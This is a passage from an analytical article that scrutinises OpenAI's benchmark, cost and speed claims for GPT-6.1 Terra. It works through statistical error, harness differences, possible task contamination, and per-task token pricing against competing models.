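| Low | 55.9% | 5.5 points |
| Medium | 57.6% | 7.2 points |
| High | 57.2% | 6.8 points |
| Xhigh | 58.5% | 8.1 points |
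| Max | 60.0% | 9.6 points |

None of these leads is close to 15 points, so OpenAI must have compared the new Terra with a fairly weak run of the old one. Its claim that the new model performs on par with GPT-6 Astra leads to the same conclusion without the chart. Astra's best published score is 59.3%. If GPT-5.6 Terra had scored 50.4% in the comparison, a 15-point gain would have put the new model at 65.4%, six points above Astra, and OpenAI would hardly have called that "on par". For the new model to match Astra after a 15-point gain, the older one would have to have scored about 44%. The simplest explanation is that both Terra models ran at medium.

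That comparison is fair, and OpenAI recommends it to developers who are switching, but customers might also care about others. Of the 15 points, 9.6 are the difference between the two models' best scores. The other 5.4 arise because the old model lost about 8 points at medium effort, while the new one loses only 2.4. Someone who already ran GPT-5.6 Terra at its best setting would gain about 7 points by switching to the new model at medium, or about 10 at max. These figures assume that 50.4% was the older model's best score, which OpenAI doesn't state in its July table.

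A drop of 8 points is surprisingly large, given that GPT-5.6 Sol lost only 1.7. In the same July post, OpenAI put Sol's best score 13.1 points above Claude Fable 5's and its score at medium 11.4 points above. The smaller models of that generation may have depended more on reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna had a mean score of 49.4% on version 1 of the benchmark, but only 26.5% on version 1.1 with reasoning switched off. This is weak evidence about Terra, because the versions differ and "off" is a much lower setting than medium. Alternatively, OpenAI may have retested the old Terra under different conditions that lowered its score at every setting.

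### Terra beside Astra and other models

Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 1.1 lists GPT-6.1 Terra, which allows a second comparison with GPT-6 Astra. In the table below, Terra's version 1 score is OpenAI's figure at max effort. The scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 come from a short list of newer leaders on the Berkeley RDI benchmark's archived page, and the rest come from the two leaderboards.

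| Model | Version 1 mean score | Version 1.1 mean score | Version 1.1 full-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 60.0% | 69.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% | 73.1% | 42.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | — | — | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.2% | 71.6% | 43.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | — | — | 46.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | — | 77.4% | 45.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 56.5% | — | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.9% | — | — |
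| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.6% | 48.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | — | — |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.7% | — | — |

On version 1, Terra at medium scores 1.7 points below Astra's best score, and Terra at max scores 0.7 points above it. On version 1.1, the full-pass rates correspond to 51 of the 122 tasks for Terra and 52 for Astra. Terra's mean score is 3.3 points lower because it earned less partial credit on the tasks it didn't finish, averaging about 48%, compared with 53% for Astra.

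"On par" seems a reasonable summary of those figures, but some coverage went further. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 claims in its headline, *OpenAI发GPT-6.1新模型！用十分之一价格，干翻GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that Terra trounces Astra at a tenth of the price, although the article itself correctly reports parity.

Terra matched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top model in September, but did not lead the field. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.2% on version 1, ahead of both models, and fully passed 53 tasks on version 1.1, two more than Terra. GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced GPT-6 Astra in November, passed 58.

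The overall scores could also hide a difference on the hardest tasks. On version 1, Astra led GPT-5.6 Terra by 8.4 points in the Near-Term tier, 5.6 in Full-Spectrum and 12.5 in Last-Exam, where Astra scored 27.4% and GPT-5.6 Terra 14.9%. GPT-6.1 Terra would have had to improve most on the hardest tasks to match Astra in every tier, but it could have reached the same average by doing better than Astra on easier tasks and worse on hard ones. Neither LLM Reference's list nor the version 1.1 leaderboard splits Terra's score by tier, so customers with unusually difficult work shouldn't assume the two models are interchangeable.

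### Could the gain be luck?

The public tasks are a small sample of the professional work that the benchmark covers. A different sample might have suited one model or the other better. The standard error gives a rough idea of how far a score would typically move from one sample to another. For n pass-or-fail tasks and a pass rate of p, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 150 tasks and a rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150) = 0.041, or about 4 percentage points. If two models each attempted a separate sample of that size, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.1² + 4.1²), or about 5.8 points. A gain of 15 points is 2.6 times that. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much, in either direction, only about once in 100 comparisons.

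The real error is probably smaller because the test gives partial credit, and scores between 0 and 1 vary less than scores that are always 0 or 1. For example, if a third of the tasks scored 1, a third 0.5 and a third 0.2, the standard error of the mean would be 2.7 points instead of 4.

Running both models on the same tasks usually helps even more. A very hard task lowers both scores, so it has little effect on the difference between them, which depends only on tasks where the models' results differ. Suppose that, out of 150 tasks, the new model passes 30 that the old one failed and fails 8 that the old one passed. It gains 22 tasks, or 14.7 points. The standard error of that gain is √(30 + 8 − 22² / 150) / 150, or 3.9 points, so the gain is now almost four times its standard error. Using the same tasks would give no advantage if the two models succeeded on unrelated sets of tasks, but models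 from the same family probably don't. If OpenAI published each model's score on every task, an exact calculation could replace these guesses.

An agent's score can also vary between attempts at the same task. Sun and colleagues ran some of their agents three times and mostly found standard deviations of 1 to 3 points in the mean score for a tier. For Codex with GPT-5.5, they were 2, 3 and 2 points in the three tiers. If the tiers vary independently, the standard deviation for the whole set is about 1.4 points, and two runs of the same agent would typically differ by about 2 points. Variation of this size could easily explain why GPT-6.1 Terra scored slightly lower at high effort than at medium, but it is too small to explain the 15-point gain.

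It matters much more for the claim of parity. If the standard error of the difference between Terra and Astra is 3 points, a measured gap of 1.7 points in Astra's favour is compatible with Terra being anywhere from about 8 points worse to 4 points better. "On par" means only that the test showed no clear difference. Measuring the gap to within 2 points either way would take about nine times as many tasks, or 1,350, which is nearly the whole collection of 1,490.

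Any score that is the best of several, such as the one OpenAI reported for Astra, is also biased slightly upward. If a model were equally good at five effort settings and each run varied by 1.4 points, the best of the five results would be about 1.6 points too high on average. Terra's 60.0% has the same bias if one picks it because it is the highest. Terra's score at medium effort does not, because OpenAI named that setting in its claim. The 1.7-point gap between that score and Astra's may therefore be partly due to comparing a single run with a best result.

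### The effect of the harness

Changing the harness can change a score by more than chance does. In June 2026, Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in five harnesses and got full-pass rates from 19.1% to 24.0%, a range of 4.9 points. With Claude Opus 4.7 in three harnesses, the range was 7.2 points. When they ran different models in the same harness, the open-source agent program OpenClaw, the range was 16.8 points, from 4.3% for Grok 4.3 to 21.1% for GPT-5.5. They concluded that the choice of model accounts for roughly three times as much of the spread as the choice among well-engineered harnesses.

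That conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because some of the models compared were very weak. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 6 points apart in OpenClaw, less than the range of Opus 4.7's scores across harnesses. When two models are close, the choice of harness can determine which one scores higher.

It can also change how large an improvement looks. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and its successor, GPT-5.5, in three of the same harnesses:

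| Harness | GPT-5.4 full-pass rate | GPT-5.5 full-pass rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 20.5% | 21.1% | 0.6 points |
| ALE-Claw | 11.8% | 23.0% | 11.2 points |
| Codex | 7.2% | 24.0% | 16.8 points |

GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 was very small in OpenClaw and much larger in Codex. The Codex result for GPT-5.4 is so low that something may have gone wrong with the run, and it doesn't appear on the archived leaderboard. Even without that result, the gain ranges from almost nothing to 11 points, depending on the harness. These are pass rates rather than mean scores, so they aren't directly comparable to OpenAI's 15 points, but they show that a gain between two models can be specific to one harness.

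The two Terra models may not have run in the same harness. LLM Reference notes that the launch post doesn't name one. The leaderboards list GPT-5.6 Terra on version 1 and GPT-6.1 Terra on version 1.1, both in Codex, so Codex is a reasonable guess for OpenAI's tests too. Even then, the two runs may have differed, because OpenAI keeps changing Codex. In September it sped up computer use and added an experimental way of handling long jobs. OpenAI explains that Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of the record, including results it didn't write down, instead of repeatedly compressing its work into a single summary. OpenAI planned to make the feature the default for Astra. If it also gave the feature to the new Terra and relied on an older run for GPT-5.6 Terra, some of the 15-point gain would come from the harness.

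A recent test of Astra gives an idea of how much memory handling can affect scores. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an agent works out what to do in unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports very different scores for Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

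| Astra's effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra's effort dropped from max to medium, it lost 24 points in the standard harness but almost nothing in the Provider Adapter. Similarly, the old Terra model seems to have lost about 8 points at medium, while the new one lost 2.4. A change of harness could in principle have produced part of the pattern in OpenAI's results, but so could a better model. Scores close to 100% also leave little room for effort to matter, so the contrast on Agents' Last Exam would probably be much smaller even if OpenAI had made the same kind of change.

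Scores have changed between publications even when the model and the named harness stayed the same. OpenAI reported a score of 40.5% for Claude Fable 5 in July and 48.7% in September. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, had a full-pass rate of 15.8% in the June paper and 27.0% on the archived leaderboard. For both models, the leaderboard run used about three to four times as many tokens as the June run, which would be consistent with a higher effort setting. The leaderboard also carries a warning that the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic supplied for the test may not have been full-strength. OpenAI's July post gives two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, 53.6% in the text and 52.7% in the table. LLM Reference describes the table's scores as "standard-mode" and warns against comparing them directly with "code-mode" results.

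These shifts make the difference between a July score and an October score an unreliable measure of improvement. Running both models again under the same conditions would give much better evidence, and the 15-point figure may well come from such a run. But the only condition OpenAI names for that figure is the effort setting.

### Practice on the public tasks

GPT-5.6 Terra came out on 9 July 2026, about a month after the benchmark. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October, when the task descriptions and input files had been public for more than four months. The newer model was therefore more likely to have been trained on the tasks or tuned to them. Either would have made the gain larger than it would be on unfamiliar tasks.

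There is no direct evidence that this happened, and the restrictions on the reference answers make simple memorization harder. Version 1.1 provides a rough check, because a model whose version 1 score depended on familiarity with particular tasks might do relatively badly on a revised set. Terra's mean score on version 1.1 was 9.8 points higher than its best on version 1. Astra's rose by 13.8 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 8.4, so Terra's gain was not unusual. But the two versions overlap. Five of the eight sample tasks on Snorkel AI's page for version 1.1 are also among the eight samples for version 1, including extracting data from a company's annual filing and diagnosing a failing payment system. A model that had practised on the first set would therefore have an advantage on both.

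OpenAI has used a stronger check in cybersecurity. When it launched Astra, it worried that the model might have seen the software vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. So it built a second version from vulnerabilities found in the previous three months. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The recent vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't measure how much Astra had memorized. But Astra's large lead over Sol on the new version is much better evidence of progress than its perfect score on the original.

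A similar test could use the private pool of Agents' Last Exam, which held 1,017 finished tasks in June. Snorkel AI's page says that the version 1.1 results, including Terra's, are based on the 122 public tasks. But it also says that private tasks "score the official leaderboard", which makes it sound as if the benchmark's organizers already run such a test.

### Who ran the tests

Terra's version 1 scores come only from OpenAI, and LLM Reference marks them as self-reported. The official leaderboard had no entry for GPT-6.1 Terra when LLM Reference recorded those scores on launch day. The version 1.1 entry appeared later. Snorkel AI calls the results on its leaderboard "submissions" and doesn't say who ran each one, so OpenAI may have supplied the version 1.1 score too.

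The exact matches between OpenAI's earlier figures and the version 1 leaderboard don't independently confirm those figures either. Separate runs would usually differ by a point or two, so both sets of figures probably come from the same runs.

The version 1.1 leaderboard can't confirm the 15-point gain directly either, because it has no row for GPT-5.6 Terra. The nearest substitute is GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored about 3 points higher than the old Terra on version 1. On version 1.1, GPT-6.1 Terra's mean score is 21.4 points higher than Sol's, and it fully passed 14 more tasks. That is consistent with a large generational improvement, but Sol's result looks odd. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash model passed one task fewer than Sol in the same harness, yet its mean score was 10.5 points higher. Sol earned unusually little partial credit, perhaps because it failed on many tasks or because there was a problem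 with the run. The safer figure is therefore the difference of 14 completed tasks, which is a gain of 11.5 percentage points over a higher-tier predecessor running at max effort.

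## Forms, invoices, drawings and video: what the other tests measure

OpenAI advertises GPT-6.1 Terra for filling out forms, interpreting technical drawings, editing videos and drafting proposals, and suggests using it to enter invoices into accounting software. The evidence is strongest for filling out forms, because OpenAI ran a second test of computer use, OSWorld 2.1, and weakest for entering invoices, which OpenAI only suggests.

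| Work | Closest test | What the agent or model does in it | What the result shows about Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling out forms | OSWorld 2.1 | Long jobs in desktop and web applications | It beats GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Entering invoices | AutomationBench | Jobs in online business software, through APIs | Only an upper limit on its score |
| Interpreting drawings | MMMU-Pro, and one task in Agents' Last Exam | Answers exam questions about images; builds a 3D model | At most, that it reads images well |
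| Editing videos | A few tasks in Agents' Last Exam | Produces a clip, an animation or a shot log | Nothing separate from the overall score |
| Drafting proposals | AA-Briefcase | Produces office documents | Nothing separate from a general index |

### Forms and OSWorld

OSWorld tests whether an agent can finish a job on a working desktop. XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong develops it. Snorkel AI, which also helped fund Agents' Last Exam, supported version 2.0 as a research and data partner. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says that version has 108 long tasks in desktop and web applications. The median task would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

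One task in the original OSWorld, from 2024, is to update a bookkeeping sheet with recent transactions from documents in a folder. The tasks in version 2.0 are much longer. In an invented example of that style, the agent would enter six employees' travel claims on an expenses website. It would have to read the receipts, look up the exchange rate for each date, fill in one form per person, leave out any hotel bill above the company's limit, and email a summary to the manager.

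When the agent stops, a program checks the final state of the virtual machine. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard page from a company that supplies browsers for AI agents, lists an average of about 27 checkpoints per task and a default limit of 500 steps. The partial score is the fraction of checkpoints the agent reached, while binary completion counts only tasks where it reached all of them. If the agent in the example met 20 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, its partial score would be 74% and its binary score would be 0.

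Steel.dev lists partial scores above 75%, but the best binary completion rate it has tracked is 32.0%, for Muse Spark 1.3. An OSWorld score in the seventies therefore doesn't mean that the agent will finish seven jobs in ten.

According to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort scored higher on OSWorld than GPT-5.6 Terra did at its best setting. This is a tougher comparison than the one behind the 15-point gain on Agents' Last Exam, where both models almost certainly ran at medium effort, which lowered the older model's score by about 8 points. Since the OSWorld result doesn't depend on handicapping the older model, GPT-6.1 Terra is probably better at this kind of work, though the size of the improvement is unclear.

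Terra's OSWorld 2.1 score is not directly comparable with the 72.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September, because Astra's score is for version 2.0. Steel.dev warns that even the 24 June and 8 August releases of version 2.0 differ in their tasks and grading. Astra ran on the August release, and only on the tasks that work without internet access. The 72.6% is also a partial score, and the best Astra got at any effort setting. If Terra's score on version 2.1 were a few points lower, the cause could be a weaker model, harder tasks, stricter grading or less reasoning.

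When Agents' Last Exam changed versions, some models' scores rose and others fell, and the same could happen with OSWorld. Comparing Terra and Astra fairly would require testing both on the same version of OSWorld, with the same tasks and measure.

OSWorld tests a whole job, so it doesn't separately measure how accurately a model clicks. For that, OpenAI uses ScreenSpot-Pro, in which the model must find a particular control in a screenshot of professional software. In September OpenAI reported 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both without extra tools. If each click independently had a 92.7% chance of being correct, an agent would complete a 20-click form without a miss only 22% of the time (0.927^20). The real figure should be much better, because most web forms have larger buttons than professional software and an agent can correct a bad click when it sees the next screenshot,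 but the clicks would still need plenty of checking.

*OSWorld2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) found that agents seldom had trouble with basic controls or code. More often, they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, or skipped checks. In the travel example, an agent might fill in every box but forget the hotel limit by the fourth employee. These results are from models older than Terra, but they still suggest that OSWorld is a better guide to long administrative jobs than to a single short form, where there is much less to forget.

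### Invoices

To enter an invoice, an agent has to read the supplier's name, the date, the invoice number, the tax and the total. It then has to match the supplier to an existing record, choose the right account, check that the invoice isn't a duplicate, and save the entry. No published score for Terra covers the whole sequence, although some tests resemble parts of it.

AutomationBench is the closest of these tests to data entry. The agent works in online business software by sending commands through APIs, without looking at a screen. In September, OpenAI reported scores of 41.4% for Astra, 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 18.1% for its own earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

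The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version, AutomationBench-AA, as part of a general index of model ability. Gemini 4 Argon has the highest score on the test, 78%. Terra is among the ten highest-scoring models on the index, so it must have taken this test too, and its score can't be higher than 78%. That limit alone is little help in judging how well Terra would handle invoices.

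The 78% can't be compared with Astra's 41.4% either. *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes Artificial Analysis' version, which has 657 tasks and scores the agent on the objectives it completes. The agent gets zero on a task if it violates a guardrail, a rule about what it must not do. For example, an agent that entered an invoice perfectly but paid it without the required approval would get zero under such a rule.

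AutomationBench is more relevant than OSWorld when a company's accounting software has an API, because a developer would probably have Terra read the invoice and send the data through the API. OSWorld is more relevant when the software can only be used through its screens. OpenAI's suggestion covers both cases.

GDP.pdf is the closest test in the index to reading invoices. It has 100 tasks across 10 fields. Each task has a question about a long PDF, and an answer counts only if it meets every requirement on a list. The best model, Muse Wonder Full, succeeds on 33% of the tasks, so Terra succeeds on no more than that. Invoices are far easier to read than long reports, so Terra's error rate on them should be much lower. Still, the result is a reason to test a model on one's own documents before trusting it with them.

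Accounting is one of 55 subfields in Agents' Last Exam. The exam has 147 public tasks, an average of fewer than three per subfield. Even if OpenAI published a separate accounting score for Terra, it would depend on a handful of tasks, which might not involve invoices.

Invoice entry also requires much greater accuracy than these tests can measure. Suppose each invoice has eight fields and the agent gets each field right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, 92.3% of invoices (0.99^8) are completely correct, and 77 in every 1,000 have at least one mistake. At 99.9% per field, only 8 in every 1,000 do. An accounts department would notice this difference within a week, but a benchmark of 100 or 150 varied tasks can't detect it.

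LeMagIT's *OpenAI casse les prix de GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) includes complaints from analysts that the benchmarks do not reflect business use well. That seems a little harsh on Agents' Last Exam, since its tasks come from practitioners' own projects, but the criticism is fair for invoices. A company could learn more from a trial on its own records. If Terra entered 300 typical invoices without a mistake, its true error rate would probably be below 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of entering all 300 correctly.

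### Drawings and MMMU-Pro

OpenAI has two kinds of evidence relevant to technical drawings. Agents' Last Exam includes an architectural task, which counts toward Terra's average but has no separate score. MMMU-Pro consists of questions that a model can answer only by reading an image.

Yue and colleagues published MMMU-Pro in 2024 as a harder version of an earlier test, MMMU. The questions are at university level and cover subjects such as engineering, medicine, business and art. A typical question might show a circuit diagram and ask for the current through one resistor. They removed questions that models could answer from the text alone, because those did not test vision. They also raised the number of answer choices from four to up to ten, which reduces the expected score for guessing from 25% to about 10%. In part of the test, the question appears inside the image, so the model has to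 read everything from a picture, much as it does with a screenshot.

The model answers each question by picking a letter, and its score is the percentage it gets right. It doesn't operate any software or submit a file.

A high score on MMMU-Pro would therefore support OpenAI's claim that Terra understands images, but only part of its claim about drawings. MMMU-Pro measures roughly the skill needed to read the height of a window from a drawing, although its questions come with answer choices that narrow down the possibilities. Because the questions are separate, they don't test whether Terra can make hundreds of readings that agree with one another, which it would need to do to produce a 3D model of the building.

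OpenAI has also used BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, on which Astra scored 95.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.3%. Astra's score isn't a reliable estimate of Terra's, even though the two models have similar averages on Agents' Last Exam, because models with the same average can have very different strengths.

According to TrustList's *GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026), OpenAI suggests on its developer page trying the model for interpreting technical drawings, matching product photos to catalogue entries and acting on application screens. Matching product photos is probably the safest of the three to automate, since a person can compare two pictures at a glance.

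### Video

Terra accepts text and images but not video or audio. An agent that uses it to edit a film has to extract still frames as images, and would need another program to transcribe any speech.

This limits what the model can look at. If each still used 1,000 tokens, Terra's context of 1.05 million tokens would hold about 1,050 stills, or 44 seconds of film at 24 frames per second. In practice, the agent would look at only a few frames from each shot. Those frames are enough to sort clips, cut out a scene or write a shot log, but they are a weaker basis for judging whether an actor's movement looks smooth across a cut or whether a sound matches the picture.

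Agents' Last Exam has several video tasks, but they are too few for Terra's overall score to show how well it does on them. OpenAI's claim that Terra "excels" at editing videos goes beyond its benchmark evidence.

### Proposals and factual errors

AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis includes in its index, is the independent test closest to drafting a proposal. It has 91 tasks in four scenarios, and the agent submits finished files. The grading compares models in pairs on task completion, quality of analysis, and presentation, then converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

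Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 1,812. GPT-6.1 Sol gained about 80 points over GPT-6 Sol, so under the usual Elo formula it would win about 61% of comparisons between the two. Its presentation rating fell slightly, so the gain came from doing the task and the analysis better. The clear, natural writing that OpenAI emphasises for Terra is only part of what matters when choosing a model to write proposals.

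A well-written proposal can also contain false statements. OpenAI describes Terra as a significant step up in factuality, and *GPT-6.1 Terra makes a strong case for being OpenAI's best bang* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Terra's error rates in OpenAI's test were significantly lower than GPT-6 Luna's. Luna is a weak baseline because few people would choose OpenAI's cheapest model to write a proposal. A comparison with GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol is more relevant to most buyers.

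AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 questions from Artificial Analysis, measures accuracy and hallucination rate separately. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. In a September 2026 article, Artificial Analysis put Sol's hallucination rate at 54%, down from 60% for its predecessor.

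Sol's 54% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. A model with the same rate that answered 60% of the questions correctly would answer 21.6% wrongly (0.54 × 40%) and admit that it didn't know the other 18.4%. The questions are also difficult by design. For these reasons, error rates from AA-Omniscience and OpenAI's test can't be compared directly, and the facts in a proposal still need checking even if a model has a low rate on either test.

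### Terminal-Bench and coding

OpenAI reports 50.3% for Terra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a text-only command window. In Artificial Analysis' set-up, the agent attempts each of 66 tasks three times. A program runs a series of checks on each result, and an attempt gets no credit if it passes only some of them.

Terra's score is 13 points above the 37.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, a higher-tier model from the previous generation, and 7.6 points below Astra's 57.9%. The gap with Astra might not be reliable, because with 66 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of a single score is about 6 points. The comparison is more precise than that suggests, though, because both models were tested on the same tasks.

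Claude Sonnet 5.5 is much further ahead. Anthropic reports a score of 70.6% for it (Aleinikov, 2026, *GPT-6.1 Terra vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Sol*). Companies' own tests can produce higher scores than independent ones. In Artificial Analysis' runs, the best score by any model is 67%, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Sonnet must have scored at least 3 points lower there than in Anthropic's test. Even so, that difference is a small part of Sonnet's 20-point lead.

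Terminal-Bench has no screens or forms, so a high score would not show that Terra can operate office software by clicking. The test is still relevant to Agents' Last Exam, where agents often write scripts instead of using the desktop tools. Better terminal skills may well account for some of Terra's gain on that exam.

Terra did better on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test from the company Cognition that covers 132 changes to real software projects. An attempt scores well if the project's maintainers would accept the change, and zero if it fails a check that would block the change. In Artificial Analysis' runs, Terra scored 42% at max effort, level with Astra and Sonnet 5.5 and 4 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. This is good independent evidence that Terra is strong for its tier, though OpenAI mainly sells it for work other than coding.

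### Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes Sol as nearly matching Astra in coding, computer use and professional work. OpenAI also puts Terra on par with Astra on Agents' Last Exam, so by its own account the two cheaper models must be close in computer use. Schenck likewise found their results very similar in many of OpenAI's tests. The clearest differences are in independent results:

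| Test | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 42% | Below 42% | Terra |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.3 | 48 | 52 | Sol |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | At most 58% | 58% | Sol, or a tie |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | At most 69% | 69% | Sol, or a tie |

The exact scores are for max effort. The limits come from rankings by Artificial Analysis, which names the four leaders on FrontierCode. Sol is not among them, so it presumably scored less than 42%. Sol ranks third on the test of scientific research in a terminal and second on the test of advanced physics, so its scores there are upper limits for the models ranked below it.

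On Agents' Last Exam, Terra at max scored 60.0%, 3.5 points more than GPT-6 Sol. But OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week, and Artificial Analysis scored the new version 4 points higher on its own index. Terra may therefore not beat GPT-6.1 Sol on Agents' Last Exam.

The scores of 48 and 52 on the Intelligence Index come from Aleinikov's report of Artificial Analysis' results. They are from the older version of the index, since Artificial Analysis gives Sol 55 on version 5, which launched the day after Terra's release. Aleinikov's score of 56 for Sonnet 5.5 on the older version and his figure for Sol's cost per task both match Artificial Analysis' own, so his 48 for Terra is very probably right.

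A four-point deficit on this index is weak evidence of how well a model does office work on a screen. The index consists mainly of text, and Artificial Analysis tests image reading separately. Knowledge work makes up only a quarter of version 5, and AutomationBench-AA only 5%. If Terra scored 20 percentage points above or below Sol at automating business software, their index scores would differ by only one point as a result.

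The effort setting can matter more than the choice between the two models. Sol scored 10 points lower at low effort than at max on version 4.3 of the index, so at low it would score about 42, six points less than Terra at max. On this evidence, Sol at a high setting is the better choice for difficult scientific or analytical work. No published result shows a clear advantage for Sol on forms and other on-screen work, so a buyer would have to try both.

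## What a task costs and how long it takes

OpenAI promotes GPT-6.1 Terra's cost and speed as much as its scores. The saving on a whole task can differ greatly from the 50% cut in token prices, depending on the number and kind of tokens the model uses.

### How the bill adds up

OpenAI's rate card for business customers gives a formula for the token charge. With prices in dollars per million tokens, it amounts to:

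token charge = (fresh input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price) / 1,000,000

Fresh input is what the model processes for the first time, such as a new screenshot. Output includes the model's reasoning, its text, and its requests to click or type. Rate-card prices are generally the same at every effort setting, so higher effort costs more only because the model uses more tokens.

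| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $0.05 | $5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 | $0.20 | $12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | — | $20 |

The input and output prices for GPT-5.6 Terra date from 30 July 2026, when OpenAI cut them by 20%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The cached price of $0.20 assumes a 90% discount on cached input, which is the discount OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* gives for both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The prices for Opus 5.5 come from *GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol ou Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), a comparison on Le Recul, a French site that reviews AI products.

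An agent that works through screenshots spends most of its tokens on rereading. Suppose a job takes 100 calls to the model. In each call, the model reads 3,000 new tokens and an average of 50,000 tokens from earlier in the job, then writes 500. The whole job uses 0.3 million tokens of fresh input, 5 million of cached input and 0.05 million of output:

| Type of token | Amount | Cost on GPT-5.6 Terra | Cost on GPT-6.1 Terra |
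|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 0.3 million | $0.60 | $0.30 |
| Cached input | 5 million | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| Output | 0.05 million | $0.60 | $0.25 |
| Total | 5.35 million | $2.20 | $0.80 |

The token counts are invented, but the total is realistic. Terra cost an average of $1.01 per task on Agents' Last Exam at max effort, according to OpenAI's launch charts as reported by Le Recul.

### One third of the cost

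In the example, the new model costs 36% as much as the old one for the same number of tokens. That is close to the "about one-third" that OpenAI reports for Agents' Last Exam. If GPT-6.1 Terra also used 8% fewer tokens of each type, it would cost about a third as much. OpenAI's claim is therefore believable, but it isn't evidence that the new model uses far fewer tokens, because lower prices per token could account for most or all of the saving.

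The saving depends on the mix of tokens. For the same number of tokens, the new model costs 50% as much as the old one for fresh input, 42% as much for output, and 25% as much for cached input. Long computer-use tasks use a lot of cached input, so they benefit most from the new prices.

These reductions don't quite match OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.1 Terra's standard prices are 50% lower than those of both GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol. All three prices are half of Sol's, but compared with GPT-5.6 Terra, fresh input is 50% cheaper, output 58% and cached input 75%. OpenAI may have used one round figure for both comparisons, or it may have cut the old model's output price again after July. If that price had fallen to $10, the cost of the old model's run in the example would drop only from $2.20 to $2.10.

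GPT-5.6 Terra's cached price matters more. If it were $0.10, the run on that model would cost $1.70, and the run on GPT-6.1 Terra would cost 47% as much. GPT-6.1 Terra would then have to use about 29% fewer tokens to bring its cost down to a third of GPT-5.6 Terra's.

A saving is worth the same to a customer whether it comes from lower prices or fewer tokens, at least until prices change. OpenAI's price cut in July made every job on GPT-5.6 Terra 20% cheaper without changing the model. Using fewer tokens would still save money if prices rose, and would usually make the job faster too.

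OpenAI probably calculated its cost figures for this benchmark from token counts and list prices, not actual bills. When it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam in July, it put Sol at roughly a quarter of Fable 5's "estimated cost". Such estimates are useful for comparing models, but a company's own bill can include other charges.

### Long jobs and extra charges

The example leaves out the cost of storing tokens in the cache. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI charges 25% more than the input price for Astra input that goes into the cache. If the same premium applied to all the fresh input in the example, the run would cost $2.35 on the old Terra and about $0.88 on the new one, which is still 37% as much.

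Long context has a larger effect. In the example, the harness regularly clears old screenshots, which keeps the earlier material at an average of 50,000 tokens per call. If the harness kept everything, the 100th call would include nearly 300,000 tokens of earlier material, and the job would use almost 15 million cached tokens instead of 5 million. Without clearing, doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the cached input, because there are twice as many calls and each includes about twice as much earlier material on average.

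According to Aleinikov, once a request to Terra or Sol exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cached prices for the whole request and raises the output price by half. In the example without clearing, the last ten calls would exceed that threshold, and the run would cost about $1.48 on GPT-6.1 Terra, compared with $0.80 when the harness keeps the context short.

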